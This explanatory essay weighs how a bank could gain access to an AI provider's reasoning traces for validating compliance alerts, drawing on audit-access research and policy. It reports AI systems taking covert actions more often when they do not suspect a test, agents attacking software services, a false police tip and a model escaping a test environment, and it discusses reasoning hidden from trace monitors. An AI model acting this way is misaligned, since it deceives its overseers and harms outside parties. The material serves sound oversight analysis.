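If fear of losing access meant the evaluator would have reported the fault only 40% of the time, the chance of a fault would fall only to 13%. The published report could be identical in both cases.

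Accountants who audit cloud companies follow agreed standards for their tests, so customers can interpret a report without seeing the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that AI evaluators have nothing comparable. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It also has no settled methods for judging whether a reasoning trace is faithful.

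In November, a committee of the UK's House of Commons asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A bank that asks for traces from its own alerts may have a better chance than the committee did, because those traces are much less sensitive than Anthropic's research data.

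### How much access does a rigorous audit need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that even a skilled auditor can't audit a model rigorously from its inputs and outputs alone. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no failure may have searched in the wrong places. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would make a bad output more likely, and so search much more efficiently. Auditors who see only inputs and outputs also can't examine parts of a system separately, so if a filter blocks a model's bad answers, they may never discover that the model produces them.

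Casper and colleagues call for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see whether bad behaviour returns. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, auditors could work through a controlled connection or at a secure site, under a legal agreement. The researchers also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge the results.

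A reasoning trace falls between these categories because the model generates it as text, but ordinary customers can't see it. Much of the argument would therefore still apply to an auditor who had every trace. Outside-the-box access may be more useful to a bank than the traces. For example, the bank could use a provider's internal record of where its model fails on financial documents to decide what to test.

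*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. With this access, auditors can query a model repeatedly, use the same method on any model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice no longer holds.

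Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts from the problem that outsiders lack the access some tests require. Apollo tests models for deception, and in one experiment with OpenAI, the researchers edited the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages suggesting that the model might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders can't run this experiment without access to raw traces and permission to change them.

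Apollo also explains why the text alone isn't enough. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote in 0.8% of cases that it might be in a test, but tools that read its internal activity found unwritten signs of this suspicion in 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to receive raw traces, internal activity, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and the ability to retrain it. Its most practical proposal is to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the provider's own staff used to evaluate the model, unless the provider can show that the evaluators don't need it.

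Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from these rules. Its argument also concerns the risk of people losing control of AI, which requires evidence about what a model might do in circumstances nobody has yet seen. A bank that tests real past alerts in their usual format has less need to edit traces. But it could apply parity in its contract by asking for any internal test results the provider relied on when it recommended the model for compliance work.

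### Evaluators' access under the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most powerful models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. According to Apollo, the code includes chains of thought, internal activity and related data in the "adequate access" that a provider's in-house evaluators should have, as appropriate.

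Providers that sign the code must also bring in independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. For monitoring after release, the code asks providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model's chains of thought, where available. Apollo still wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

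Unlike the banking rules, the code therefore treats reasoning traces as something outsiders may need to see. But it gives a bank's validators no right to see them. The code is voluntary, and the evaluators it refers to study large-scale dangers such as loss of control. Customers also lack the European Commission's powers to request information and access to models, which began on 2 August 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

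### Accountability and the providers' objections

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make their models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, an Anthropic agent sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

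After incidents like these, investigators have to reconstruct what a system did and why. In the Hugging Face case, most of their evidence came from transcripts. The argument for access is weaker for the restaurant alert, because the bank is responsible for missing a suspicious customer whatever the model wrote. But a trace could help establish whether the bank or the provider should have noticed the fault. If only the provider holds the trace, it controls the evidence about its own product.

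Providers have serious reasons to limit access beyond the risk that rivals will copy their models. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors. Everyone who receives sensitive material also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, and that others probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but regarded both incidents as near misses.

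Most of these objections apply to giving out copies of traces, not to letting validators read them. If validators read the traces in a secure room, or the provider reported only a count from them, there would be no extra copies to steal. Either option would take the provider's staff time, which a large customer could pay for.

### Running an open-weight model instead

A bank that can't get reasoning traces from providers can use an open-weight model for the alerts. The open model makes the recommendations itself, so its traces come from the decisions the bank wants to examine. The bank can read, edit and store them without trusting a provider to send the right text.

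The open model may be less capable. Suppose it misses 20 of the year's 1,000 suspicious alerts and the hosted one misses 10. The bank would then miss ten more alerts a year in return for access to the traces. That would be worthwhile only if reading them helped the bank correct faults that caused at least ten misses, and the evidence on how well people find errors in traces gives little reason to assume it would. If the two models perform about equally on the bank's own alerts, the open one is easier to validate.

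### Reasoning that was never text

The arrangements described here all pass text between parties, so none of them can recover reasoning that the model did not write down. Suppose a model does most of its reasoning internally, perhaps using recurrent depth, and its whole trace for the restaurant is "In line with last year. Close." A contract would give the bank only those six words, and a validator in a secure room or an auditor who decrypted the trace two years later would see nothing more. If the bank asked how many traces relied on an earlier closed alert, the provider could truthfully leave this one out of the count, even if the March alert had decided the outcome. Using an open-weight model would not help if it worked the same way.

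Access to a model's internal activity, which Apollo requests, is the only form of access discussed here that could reveal more than the text the model writes, but the tools it requires are still immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. An evaluator can sometimes detect specific things, such as signs that the model has recognised a test, but can't yet use the model's internal activity to fully explain why it closed an alert.

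A bank can still ask the provider how well the model performs similar tasks when it must answer without writing out its reasoning first, and require the provider to report any change in that performance. If the model does nearly as well without a trace, the bank has little reason to pay for access to its traces.
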